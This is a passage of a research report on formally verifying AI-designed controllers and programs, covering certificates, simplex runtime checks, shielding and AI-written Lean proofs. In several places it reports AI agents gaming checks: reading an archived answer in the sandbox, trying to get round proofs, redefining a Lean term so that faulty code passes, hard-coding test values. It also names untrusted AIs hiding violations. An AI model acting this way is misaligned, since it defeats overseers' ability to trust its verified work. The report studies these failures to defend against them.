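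A more serious weakness is that a language model also takes part in the checking. It chooses the solver and may replace functions such as the sine with polynomial approximations, in which case the proof applies to a slightly different system. That may be acceptable with a cooperative model, but an untrusted research AI could choose an approximation that hides a violation.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conditions exact and fixed. A language model proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. Ordinary code then turns the conditions into separate mathematical statements, which go first to SMT solvers. If the solvers can't settle a statement, a language model tries to prove it in Lean. The model can't change the statement, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or additional axioms. The paper's 105 problems include 25 with five or more state variables.

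The system verified 81 of the 105 problems, including 63 on the first proposal, without feedback. It verified 66 of the 80 problems taken from earlier papers, but only 15 of the 25 that the researchers made harder or built themselves. It verified 40 of the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could attempt, while those tools together verified 11 under the same strict conditions. The whole run took two and a half hours.

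The model repaired far more Lean proofs when it was given the error messages. Cao and colleagues tested this on 26 statements for which the first proof attempt had failed. When they told the model only that its proof was wrong, it repaired one of the 26 proofs. With the raw error messages it repaired 17, and with an organised summary of the errors it repaired 21.

The 81 certificates depend on 296 statements, and SMT solvers settled 253 of them without producing a proof that Lean could check. Users therefore have to trust several large solvers as well as Lean's small proof checker. The neural network competition has the same problem.

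### Spacecraft controllers with Lean proofs

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of whether AI systems can design verified special-purpose agents. Its name and its division of trust come from Necula's proof-carrying code. A language model proposes a controller and a certificate together, an exact check accepts or rejects the pair, and the next round builds on the best designs. Once in use, the controller runs without the language model.

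The researchers set three tasks for a spacecraft. In the first, it has to dock with a target about a metre away without breaking a speed limit, and the aim is to prove the shortest possible docking time. In the second, it chases a target that can fire its thrusters in any way within a limit, and the aim is to prove that it gets as close as possible. In the third, it has to correct its orientation, and the aim is to prove that this works from the largest possible error.

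People chose the form of every controller and certificate in advance, and the models only filled in the numbers. For docking and pursuit, the thrust is a fixed matrix times the position and velocity, and the certificate is a quadratic function, like *x*²/9 but with four variables. Checking the certificate with exact fractions takes milliseconds and avoids the rounding errors that affected the ACAS Xu verifiers. The best design from each method also has a Lean proof. For pursuit, the theorem covers every strategy the target could follow.

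Each model took part in 20 searches per task and generated between an eighth and a fifth of the proposals. A conventional algorithm generated the rest. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Docking time (steps, lower is better) | Pursuit distance (lower is better) | Orientation error (degrees, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 | 98.5 |
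| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 | 99.9 |
| Best standard method | 52 | 0.0339 | 105.2 |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.0286 | not tried |
| Design tuned by hand | not tried | not tried | 126.9 |

Astra and Sol beat the standard methods in every docking and pursuit search. The researchers suspected that the standard methods chose poor certificates, so they added a classical optimiser that adjusts the certificate to the goal, which closed most of the gap. On orientation, the only one of the three tasks with nonlinear dynamics, no model did detectably better than the best standard method in the main comparison. A human design also beat the median of every search on this task, although the researchers had deliberately started the searches from weak designs. The models were thus good at choosing the numbers, but conventional software was nearly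 as good. *SLyM* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose the terms of a Lyapunov function and an optimiser to compute the coefficients.

In another experiment directly relevant to ARIA's workflow, Jain and colleagues ran a conventional docking search that ranked designs by their performance in simulation and ignored certificates. It produced 10,120 new designs, and none passed the check. When the same search reserved half its places for certified designs, 515 of the new ones passed. The researchers then looked for new certificates for 9,399 of the uncertified controllers and found them for only two. Like the failed attempts to certify frozen neural networks, this suggests that developers should look for the proof while they design the agent. The other controllers may still be safe, since they might have certificates of a kind nobody tried.

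The researchers also let language models run the entire search, able to write and execute code. One of these systems read an archived answer that was accessible from its sandbox. This did not make its design unsafe, because the design still had to pass the exact check, but the researchers concluded that the method must include isolating the proposer.

As usual, the proofs depend on the world model. When the researchers halved the strength of one thruster, only one of Astra's 20 docking designs still passed. When told about the change, Astra found new, equally good designs in all four searches that finished before the spending limit. An operator who didn't know about the weak thruster would have had a valid proof for the spacecraft as it was before the thruster weakened.

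Quadratic certificates also avoid the grid. One for 400 variables would have about 80,000 coefficients, which is large but manageable. But real equipment has limits that a simple matrix doesn't capture. When Jain and colleagues capped the thrust, the Lean proof had to cover nine cases, because each of two thrusters could be below, within or above its range. The same proof for 200 batteries with limited power would have 3²⁰⁰ cases, so a person or a research AI would have to find a different argument.

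## The black-box simplex architecture: checking each action before it is taken

A proof made before release has to cover every state the fleet of 200 batteries could be in, while a runtime check only has to handle the states that occur, one decision at a time.

Dalrymple expects released agents to work this way. He told the Future of Life Institute that a large neural network would choose the actions, a much smaller one would only have to keep the system safe, and a runtime check would determine which of them is in control. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops the version that Dalrymple cites in his thesis. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

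### One time step

The black-box simplex architecture builds on the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is unrelated to the simplex algorithm in Reluplex. The original design pairs a capable but unverified main controller with a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and switches to the backup when the main controller is about to do something unsafe. Proving the backup safe is the hard part. Standard methods can produce a provably safe backup if the system's equations are linear, but no direct method exists for nonlinear ones.

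Mehmood and colleagues therefore check the backup's plans instead of the backup itself. Each time step goes like this:

1. The main controller reads the state and proposes one action.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this action and ends in a condition that can safely last forever, such as a parked car.
3. The runtime check follows the plan through the world model. If disturbances or sensor errors are possible, it calculates every state they could lead to.
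4. If all these states are safe, the new plan replaces the stored one. If any is unsafe, or if the calculation takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

Suppose a cart is 11 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. At the start of each second, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per second or leave it unchanged, and it holds that speed for the second. The main controller proposes speeding up to 4 metres per second, which would leave the cart 7 metres from the wall. Braking from there takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so the cart could still stop 1 metre short of the wall. The check therefore accepts the proposal, and the cart speeds up.

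The main controller now proposes to stay at 4. That would leave the cart 3 metres from the wall when it still needs 6 to brake, so the check rejects the action. The cart follows the stored plan instead and slows to 3. It is then 4 metres from the wall and needs 2 + 1 = 3 metres to brake. A check limited to the next second would have approved staying at 4, because the cart would not have hit the wall by then.

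A state is recoverable if the backup can take over from that state and keep the system safe from then on. At speed 4, the cart's state is recoverable with 7 metres left, but not with 3.

### Why the proof can leave out the network

The proof that this works is by induction, like the battery proof at the start. Suppose the stored plan is safe at some step. The system either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check. It then carries out the first action of a safe plan, and the remaining actions are a safe plan for the state it reaches. So if the system starts with a safe plan, it has one at every step.

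This argument doesn't depend on either controller. Both could output nonsense or loop forever, and the system would still have its stored plan. The size of the network doesn't matter either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes simplex for controllers that contain foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a check that rejected every plan would keep the cart parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the main controller always stays in control if it proposes only actions that lead to recoverable states, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the check accepts every safe plan. A poor backup therefore reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe.

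This architecture suits ARIA's plan well because an untrusted research AI could design both controllers. People would still have to trust the world model, the sensors and the check, and keep the controllers from tampering with them. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware from the check so that they can't crash it.

Dalrymple's version relies more on the backup. His check calculates the probability that the next action leads to an unrecoverable state, and he wants a proof before release that the backup, starting from any recoverable state, will very probably keep the system safe. The proof covers a small network with a simple task, and the check has to predict only one step ahead instead of a whole plan.

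### Small risks at every step

If the check accepts actions with a small chance of failure, the risk adds up over many steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes about 316 million steps a year. If each step has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year can be as high as 316 million divided by a billion, or about 32 percent. If that limit holds at every step regardless of what happened before, the formula used earlier for small errors in the world model lowers the bound to about 27 percent.

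To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, each step can add a risk of only about 3 in 10 trillion. Nobody could confirm this by testing, because a controller that just met the limit would fail about once in 10,000 years. The risk has to be calculated using the world model, which would need to be accurate about extremely rare events.

Mehmood and colleagues set hard limits on the disturbances and pass a plan only if it is safe for every disturbance within those limits, so they have no risk per step to add up. The uncertainty remains, though, because a gust of wind could exceed the limits.

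### Robots and fighter jets

Mehmood and colleagues tested their design in two simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side without colliding. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting short their calculations. In a run with seven robots, the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The check rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety.

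In a run with 12 robots, the check rejected the main controller's action ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. The researchers counted takeovers only in this run and did not measure how much time they added.

In the second simulation, F-16 fighter jets flew towards the centre of a circle. The main controller flew each jet straight across. The backup used neural networks from the ACAS Xu project, adapted from encounters between two aircraft to larger groups. The new check required a separation of 1,500 feet. For comparison, the researchers also ran the simulation without the check, relying on these networks alone to avoid collisions.

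| Aircraft | Closest distance, ACAS Xu networks alone | Closest distance, with the runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In a test with 15 aircraft, two unsafe controllers combined with a check produced a safe crossing. The aircraft flew a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a separate test of seven aircraft, the researchers changed the required separation to 1,000 feet and then to 500 feet by editing the check. Making the same change in ACAS Xu would have required recomputing its advice and retraining its networks.

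The row for four aircraft shows that the networks alone kept the jets more than a mile apart, whereas the check let the main controller fly them within 100 feet of the limit. Flying that close is efficient if the model is accurate. But a hostile controller could deliberately keep a system at the edge of what the check allows, where a small error in the model does the most damage. Designers would need to build a margin for such errors into the limit.

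The aircraft model also had no wind or sensor error, so the check only had to simulate one future for each plan. In the robot test, the researchers allowed for uncertainty, and calculating all the possible positions of seven robots took about 2 of the 300 milliseconds available. But the robots' equations are linear, and the same calculation is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the 15 jets, which have 240 variables.

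The researchers' laptop ran the simple simulation of one jet about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 jets one after another, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of each jet's flight in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would need faster or parallel computation.

### Backups with proofs of their own

The check can take much less computation if the backup has been proved safe in advance. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) used this approach in a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. The backup was a droop controller, a simple type that power engineers have long used, and the researchers proved it safe with a barrier certificate before the system ran.

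This certificate is negative at every unsafe state, and the backup can recover from any state where it is positive. The check estimates the certificate's value one step ahead and allows for the largest possible error in the estimate. Suppose the value is now 5, the network's action would lower it by about 2, and the error is at most 1. The next value will be at least 2, so the network stays in control. If the value were now 2, it could fall to −1, so the backup would take over.

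Damare and colleagues report that the system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network to make it misbehave. The microgrids had at most three energy sources, so the experiment is little evidence about finding a certificate for 200 batteries.

In the original simplex architecture, the backup kept control permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network while the backup is in control, then returns control to the network when it is safe. Retraining would normally invalidate a proof about a network, but the safety argument still holds here because it doesn't depend on the network.

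Brief takeovers by the backup controller need not disrupt the task much. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a controller had to follow a path without straying more than a metre from it. In three runs, the backup took over three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the system stayed within the limit. The researchers did part of the analysis in advance and the rest while the system was running, because an analysis done entirely in advance has to be cautious enough for every situation, and a full analysis at runtime may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

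### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield blocks unsafe actions or replaces them with safe ones, often during training as well as after release. Usually, a program works out in advance which actions are safe in every state of a finite model. The largest model in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) had about 87,000 states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities.) The fleet of 200 batteries has far too many states to work through in advance. The black-box simplex check doesn't need to do this, because it examines only what could follow from the current state.

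A classical shield blocks every action that could contribute to an accident, however unlikely. This can leave an agent with few allowed actions, so later shields allow some risk at each step. Heck and colleagues show that limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the total risk. In one of their examples, an agent faces an unavoidable 10 percent risk and can choose to take two more risks of 10 percent each. An existing type of shield allows both choices, but together the three risks come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

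They also prove that no shield can always keep the total within a limit and never interfere with an agent that would have met it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50 percent. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that would choose it in both rooms exceeds it. When an agent tries to take the fatal door in one room, the shield can't distinguish between these two cases because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room.

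Heck and colleagues decide in advance where the agent may take its permitted risk. Their shield starts strict. After each run, it permits more of the choices the agent tried to make, as long as the worst combination of permitted choices keeps the risk within the limit. In a drone delivery task, an agent without a shield had a 91 percent chance of an accident. A classical shield allowed 16 percent of its actions. The new shield allowed 73 percent at a permitted risk of 20 percent, but only 16 percent at a permitted risk of 1 percent. For a more cautious agent in a smaller version of the task, the share of allowed actions did rise at a permitted risk of 1 percent, from 55 to 81 percent. The shield checked about 700 decisions a second in the slowest case, which is fast enough for most equipment.

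All this assumes that the probabilities in the model are right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by using sets of probabilities, much as Dalrymple proposes for world models, and guarantees safety for the worst member of the set. Other shields don't need a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre will end safely. Such estimates may be good enough for ordinary training, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate, as *ProSh* (2025) acknowledges for a similar method. If an untrusted research AI trained the estimator, people would again have to trust a network.

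### When there is no way back

A runtime check can protect a system only if the system can reach a safe state. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land at the nearest emergency site, and a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. Circling is only temporarily safe, because aircraft run out of fuel. Idling batteries may not be safe either, because if a grid has come to depend on them, idling all 200 on a winter evening could cause a blackout.

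Some tasks have no safe fallback, at least for a while. A spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing can't stop and wait. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through closing an artery may kill the patient. Other actions can't be undone, such as releasing a modified organism or publishing dangerous information. For these, the check would have to predict all the important consequences before the action, which is the modelling problem that runtime checks were supposed to make easier.

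The check also has to know the current state. If a sensor on the cart reads 11 metres when the wall is 9 metres away, the check will approve the first action, and the cart will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can. As with the battery's charge sensor, designers can allow for errors of a known size, but the range of possible states widens over time, so the check will reject more plans as the errors grow. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the simplex idea to perception as well as control, because a verified backup is of little use if it relies on wrong information about its surroundings.

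Running several copies of the check protects against a broken processor but not against a mistake in the program. According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear industry's main concern about shared failures in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the industry usually guards against this by using different designs.

Separate agents create a further problem. In Mehmood and colleagues' tests, one check covered all the robots or aircraft together. If two companies' vehicles each have their own check, whether one vehicle's plan is safe may depend on what the other does next. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes safety as substantially harder to establish when independent controllers interact. Separate checks on the thousand regional battery fleets that all start charging on the same cold evening would help only if each check's model included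 the other fleets.

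## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

Runtime checks and proof checkers are programs, and a mistake in either can undermine every guarantee that relies on it. ARIA's plan therefore needs verified software even if all its agents work in the physical world. Software is also the field where untrusted AI systems have gone furthest in writing both a product and its proof, partly because the world model is so simple. For a program that sorts a list, the world model consists of the rules of the programming language and the lists the program may receive.

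### Write, check, try again

In the usual method, the specification comes first, and a language model then writes code together with a proof that the code meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, possibly with bugs. Their test works like this:

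1. The model receives a file that contains the specification and has gaps for the code and the proof.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the answer for known tricks, such as a command that makes the checker skip a proof.
4. The checker accepts the file or returns error messages.
5. If there are errors, the model reads them and tries again. On most tasks it gets five attempts.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. The model writes a loop that reads each number and stores the largest so far. This code is correct, but the checker may still reject it because the checker doesn't run the loop and can't determine what will be true after an unknown number of rounds.

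On its next attempt, the model adds an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop: the remembered number is one of those read so far, and none of those is larger. The checker confirms that the invariant is true after the first number, that it stays true after each further number, and that it implies the specification once the loop has read the whole list. The proof that the battery never exceeds 95 percent has the same structure.

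In Dafny and Verus, two languages built for verification, an SMT solver can often work out the rest of the proof. In Lean, the author normally writes a series of commands, called tactics, that build the proof step by step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that covers all three languages, therefore classes Lean as interactive.

### Three languages, three success rates

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and older benchmarks, and used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The researchers tested nine models without giving them any special training.

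| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| At least one of the nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| At least one model, short exercises from the HumanEval collection only | 93% | 26% | 8% |

The last row compares nearly the same exercises in all three languages, so the differences aren't just due to harder tasks. Bursuc and colleagues suggest several causes. Dafny's whole numbers can be any size, but Verus checks programs written in Rust, whose numbers have a maximum size, so a Verus proof about addition must also show that the sum fits. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it. Models have mostly learned to use Lean for proving mathematical theorems, not facts about programs. A person writing Lean also sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models saw it only five times per task.

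That last disadvantage came from the test, not from Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, argues that step-by-step feedback helps an AI guide its search, while a solver that only answers pass or fail gives it nothing to learn from. Later results lend this some support. The 161 Lean exercises in the last row come from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published a few months earlier. The nine models together solved 13 of them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gave the same exercises to agents that could consult Lean as they worked, and one running GPT-5.4 solved 105. Some of the improvement is due to newer models and more time.

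*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, has 189 Lean problems. The nine models together solved 25 percent of them in Lean, 47 percent in Verus and 87 percent in Dafny. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a plain-language description of each program did not help. Giving models more attempts improves results up to a point. In *AxDafny* (2026), which lets a model repair its Dafny code over many rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better after five rounds than GPT-5.5 on its low effort setting did after fifteen.

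### Whole repositories

Real verified software consists of many files whose proofs depend on each other. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 statements from 11 existing Lean projects, including work on compilers and circuits. The code was already written, and the agents had to supply the missing proofs. Two general programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, proved 93 to 100 of the statements without special tools, at a cost of $68 to $157 for the whole set. An earlier system using Gemini 3 Pro had proved 65.

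Some of these proofs rest on lemmas in the original projects whose own proofs have gaps or assume that compiled code is correct. The same agents proved 82 to 89 if proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Lwin's own framework, which adds a second AI to review each proof, raised the best result to 96.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the harder task of writing both the code and the proofs for an entire repository. They translated 43 real repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. One specification requires a bank ledger to give every newly created account a balance of zero. The best agent, running GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes. The next best, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. No agent completed any of the ten hardest repositories, even when given the code and asked only to prove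 it correct. More recent models may do better.

The best agent proved 87 percent of the individual specifications. But the code may violate some of the remaining 13 percent, rather than just lack proofs for them. The successful runs usually built a shared library of lemmas, which made up about three quarters of their proof text. For the ledger, one such lemma might be that transfers never change the total of all balances. Many proofs could use this fact even if no specification mentions it. Agents that tried to prove each specification separately tended to get stuck.

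### Sorting with an empty list

A program can pass all these checks and still be useless. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that whenever *i* < *j*, the number at position *i* of the output is at most the number at position *j*. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order.

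The missing clause is that every number must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Given 3, 1, 2, a program that returns the empty list violates this clause, because 3 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. The proof would have to show that 0 equals 1, so the checker rejects the program. Together with the clause that the output must be sorted, the new clause allows only 1, 2, 3. Requiring instead that the output be as long as the input would allow 0, 0, 0, and also requiring that it contain only numbers from the input would still allow 1, 1, 1.

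Even then, the specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. The program could try every order of the numbers until it found one that was sorted. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion a second this could take 77 years. Ye and colleagues found milder cases in five runs, where agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. The specification for an agent that acts every minute would need to include a time limit.

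Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every common element to be in the result.

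An automated test found this gap by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. For the sorting program, the test might replace the correct output 1, 2, 3 with an empty list. The first specification would accept the empty list, which reveals the missing clause. The test can find only gaps that its alterations expose.

Agents also find the kind of clause that rules out the empty list especially hard to prove. In Ye and colleagues' tests, specifications requiring the output to account for all relevant inputs had the highest failure rate, 47 percent. An AI that optimizes for easy proofs therefore has an incentive to choose a specification without such a clause.

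### How often the specification is wrong

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the solutions that had passed their checks. About 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had poorly translated specifications. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. The researchers did not count this as cheating, since the program met the specification.

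Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER to avoid specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Sosso and colleagues still found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding. One common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if". For example, "for every number *n*, if *n* is in the output, then *n* is positive" becomes "for every number *n*, *n* is in the output and *n* is positive". No program can satisfy the second version, because no list contains every number.

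When the agents tried to prove programs correct against CLEVER's faulty entries, they reported the fault in about half of the entries. In 24 to 34 others, depending on the agent, they produced a program and a valid proof that it met the faulty specification. A proof attempt is therefore a useful test of a specification, but it can't replace an audit. It is more likely to reveal requirements that are too strict, because no proof can succeed, than requirements that are too weak.

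Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. In ARIA's workflow, the research AI could likewise prove that the requested agent is impossible to build, instead of cheating.

Agents sometimes cheat. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the best agent tried to get round the proof on 14 percent of the specifications it left unsolved, and the grader rejected those attempts. Lwin describes a trick that changes the meaning of a specification without changing its text. In Lean's library, "IsGreatest" means that a number belongs to a set and nothing in the set exceeds it. If a proof file redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a program for finding the largest number can be proved correct even if it returns the first number it reads. Lwin's checker looks for such redefinitions,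 and Lean's strict procedure for checking potentially malicious proofs also guards against them.

These figures don't measure how often a research AI would exploit a weak specification if it were trying to do harm. The models were mostly trying to finish a task, and exploiting a weak specification was the easiest way to do that.

### Why specifications are harder than proofs

A model can keep trying proofs until the checker accepts one, but no program can check whether a specification expresses what people want. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Only the person who made the request can say which they meant.

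CLEVER originally tried to measure specification writing by comparison with a human-written reference. The model reads a description in ordinary language, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves it correct. In 2025, the best systems completed all these steps for 1 of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed them for 59. When they instead accepted any specification that the agent judged to be a valid reading of the description, it succeeded on 151.

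The researchers inspected the agent's judgements and found them reliable, but the gap between 59 and 151 shows how much the result depends on the comparison. Some references were wrong, and some descriptions had several reasonable interpretations. The researchers asked Claude to write every reasonable specification for 105 of the problems, and only 15 of the 290 it produced matched the reference. Two of the problems depended on unsolved questions in mathematics, including the Collatz conjecture.

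*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that failures are hard to diagnose when one model writes the specification, the code and the proof, because any of the three could be at fault. A successful proof can also be misleading, because a model that misunderstands the request may make the same mistake in the specification and the code, and the proof will still succeed.

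Users can correct such misunderstandings without reading formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar search for disputed cases to audit specifications, but the programs in the TiCoder study were short, and the developers could recognise the right answers at once.

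De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The sorting program that tries every order would work well as the specification. An AI system could write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result, so people would only have to read the slow one.

### The zlib library in Lean

The best-known large example is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, gave the job to Claude, which had no special training in proving theorems. De Moura reports that Claude needed minimal human guidance. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the proof is 32,000 lines long and the work took about a week.

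Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format in Lean, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved several theorems, the most important of which is that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

The theorem holds at every compression level for any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). Claude introduced this limit, which is not part of zlib, by giving the program a limited supply of steps and choosing a bound large enough for the proof to succeed. By June 2026, the developers of Lean had shown a version of the theorem that replaced the fixed bound with one the user can set.

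Taken alone, this theorem has a gap like the one in the sorting specification. If "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, the equation would still be true, but the files would be no smaller and other programs couldn't read them. The evidence that the Lean version reads and writes the real format comes partly from the tests. The proof doesn't cover speed, and in February 2026 a faster version and a proof that it matches the first were still in progress. The proof also doesn't cover the code that reads ZIP archives or the runtime software that every Lean program relies on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports a fault in each.

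De Moura contrasts zlib with a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. The compiler can build Linux, but nobody has proved it correct, and he says it contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. He concedes that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

Lwin reports another proof of similar size, which GPT-6 Astra wrote in about 28,600 lines of Lean. It shows, among other things, that every computation in the calculus of constructions, a formal language related to the logic underlying Lean, eventually ends. A person helped with strategy and with restarting the work after failures. An independent proof checker accepted the result. AI systems can now write very long proofs, though both projects started from exact mathematical definitions.

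### Replacing a network with a program

A special-purpose agent may need to do something that nobody knows how to program. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed training a neural network to do such a task, then using AI tools to work out which algorithm the network had learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code met the specification. The agent would run this code instead of the network.

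*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automatically turns small recurrent networks into code. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep an internal state. MIPS converts the network's states into a short list of whole numbers, records how each input changes them, and searches for a simple formula that fits the record. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, when asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 of the tasks but failed 13 that MIPS solved.

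Binary addition shows why a program extracted from a network is easier to verify than the network itself. Suppose a network reads two binary numbers from right to left, one pair of digits *a* and *b* at a time, and its state turns out to be the carry *c*, which is 0 or 1. The extracted program computes *s* = *a* + *b* + *c*, writes 0 if *s* is even and 1 if it is odd, and carries 1 if *s* is at least 2. In every case, *s* equals the written digit plus twice the new carry, so no step loses or adds value. If the program writes the final carry at the front, the result is the correct sum for numbers of any length. Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark includes a task with exactly this requirement.

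Since then, language models have become much better at writing programs directly. Tegmark also co-authored the vericoding benchmark, in which models write programs from the specification instead of extracting them from a trained network. Extraction could still be useful where a network has learned a method that neither people nor language models can supply. It will be less useful if the network's skill doesn't reduce to a short algorithm, which may well be true of recognising a runway in a camera image.

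Another approach keeps the network but requires a proof with each answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "self-proving models", which prove to a fixed verifier that an output is correct. As with the certificates for two-coloured graphs, each proof covers only one answer.

### From programs to physical agents

A proof about a sorting program covers everything that matters about sorting except speed, but a proof about a battery controller also needs a model of the sensor, the charger and the battery. None of the benchmarks tests whether an AI system can write such a model.

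Another difficulty is that most tasks in these benchmarks concern functions that take an input and return an output, whereas a controller acts repeatedly while its surroundings change. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their repositories include hardly any software in which several processes run at once or the order of events matters, because such software was too hard to translate into Lean.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) discusses AI agents that follow instructions in ordinary language and act through other software, and describes their behaviour as only partially specified. Even after a run, two monitors may disagree about whether the agent broke its specification, because each works from a different record of events. For example, if one monitor logs a battery's temperature every second and another every minute, a 20-second peak above 45 °C may appear only in the first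 log. The specification would have to state which measurements count.

Verified software can help most with the parts of ARIA's plan that are ordinary programs with exact requirements, such as the proof checker, the runtime check and the tool that turns a verified network into installable code. In the cart example, the runtime check must accept a plan only if every position in it is short of the wall. An AI system could plausibly write that check today, together with a Lean proof that it meets this requirement for every plan.

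## What went wrong in systems that had been proved correct

Even if an AI system writes the cart's runtime check and proves it correct, the cart could still hit the wall because of something the proof doesn't cover. Engineers have used verified software long enough to know where such failures usually begin.

### A verified compiler and random programs

A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions for a processor. The worst compiler bugs produce wrong code without warning, because a correct program then misbehaves and the programmer has no reason to suspect the compiler. To look for such bugs, Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

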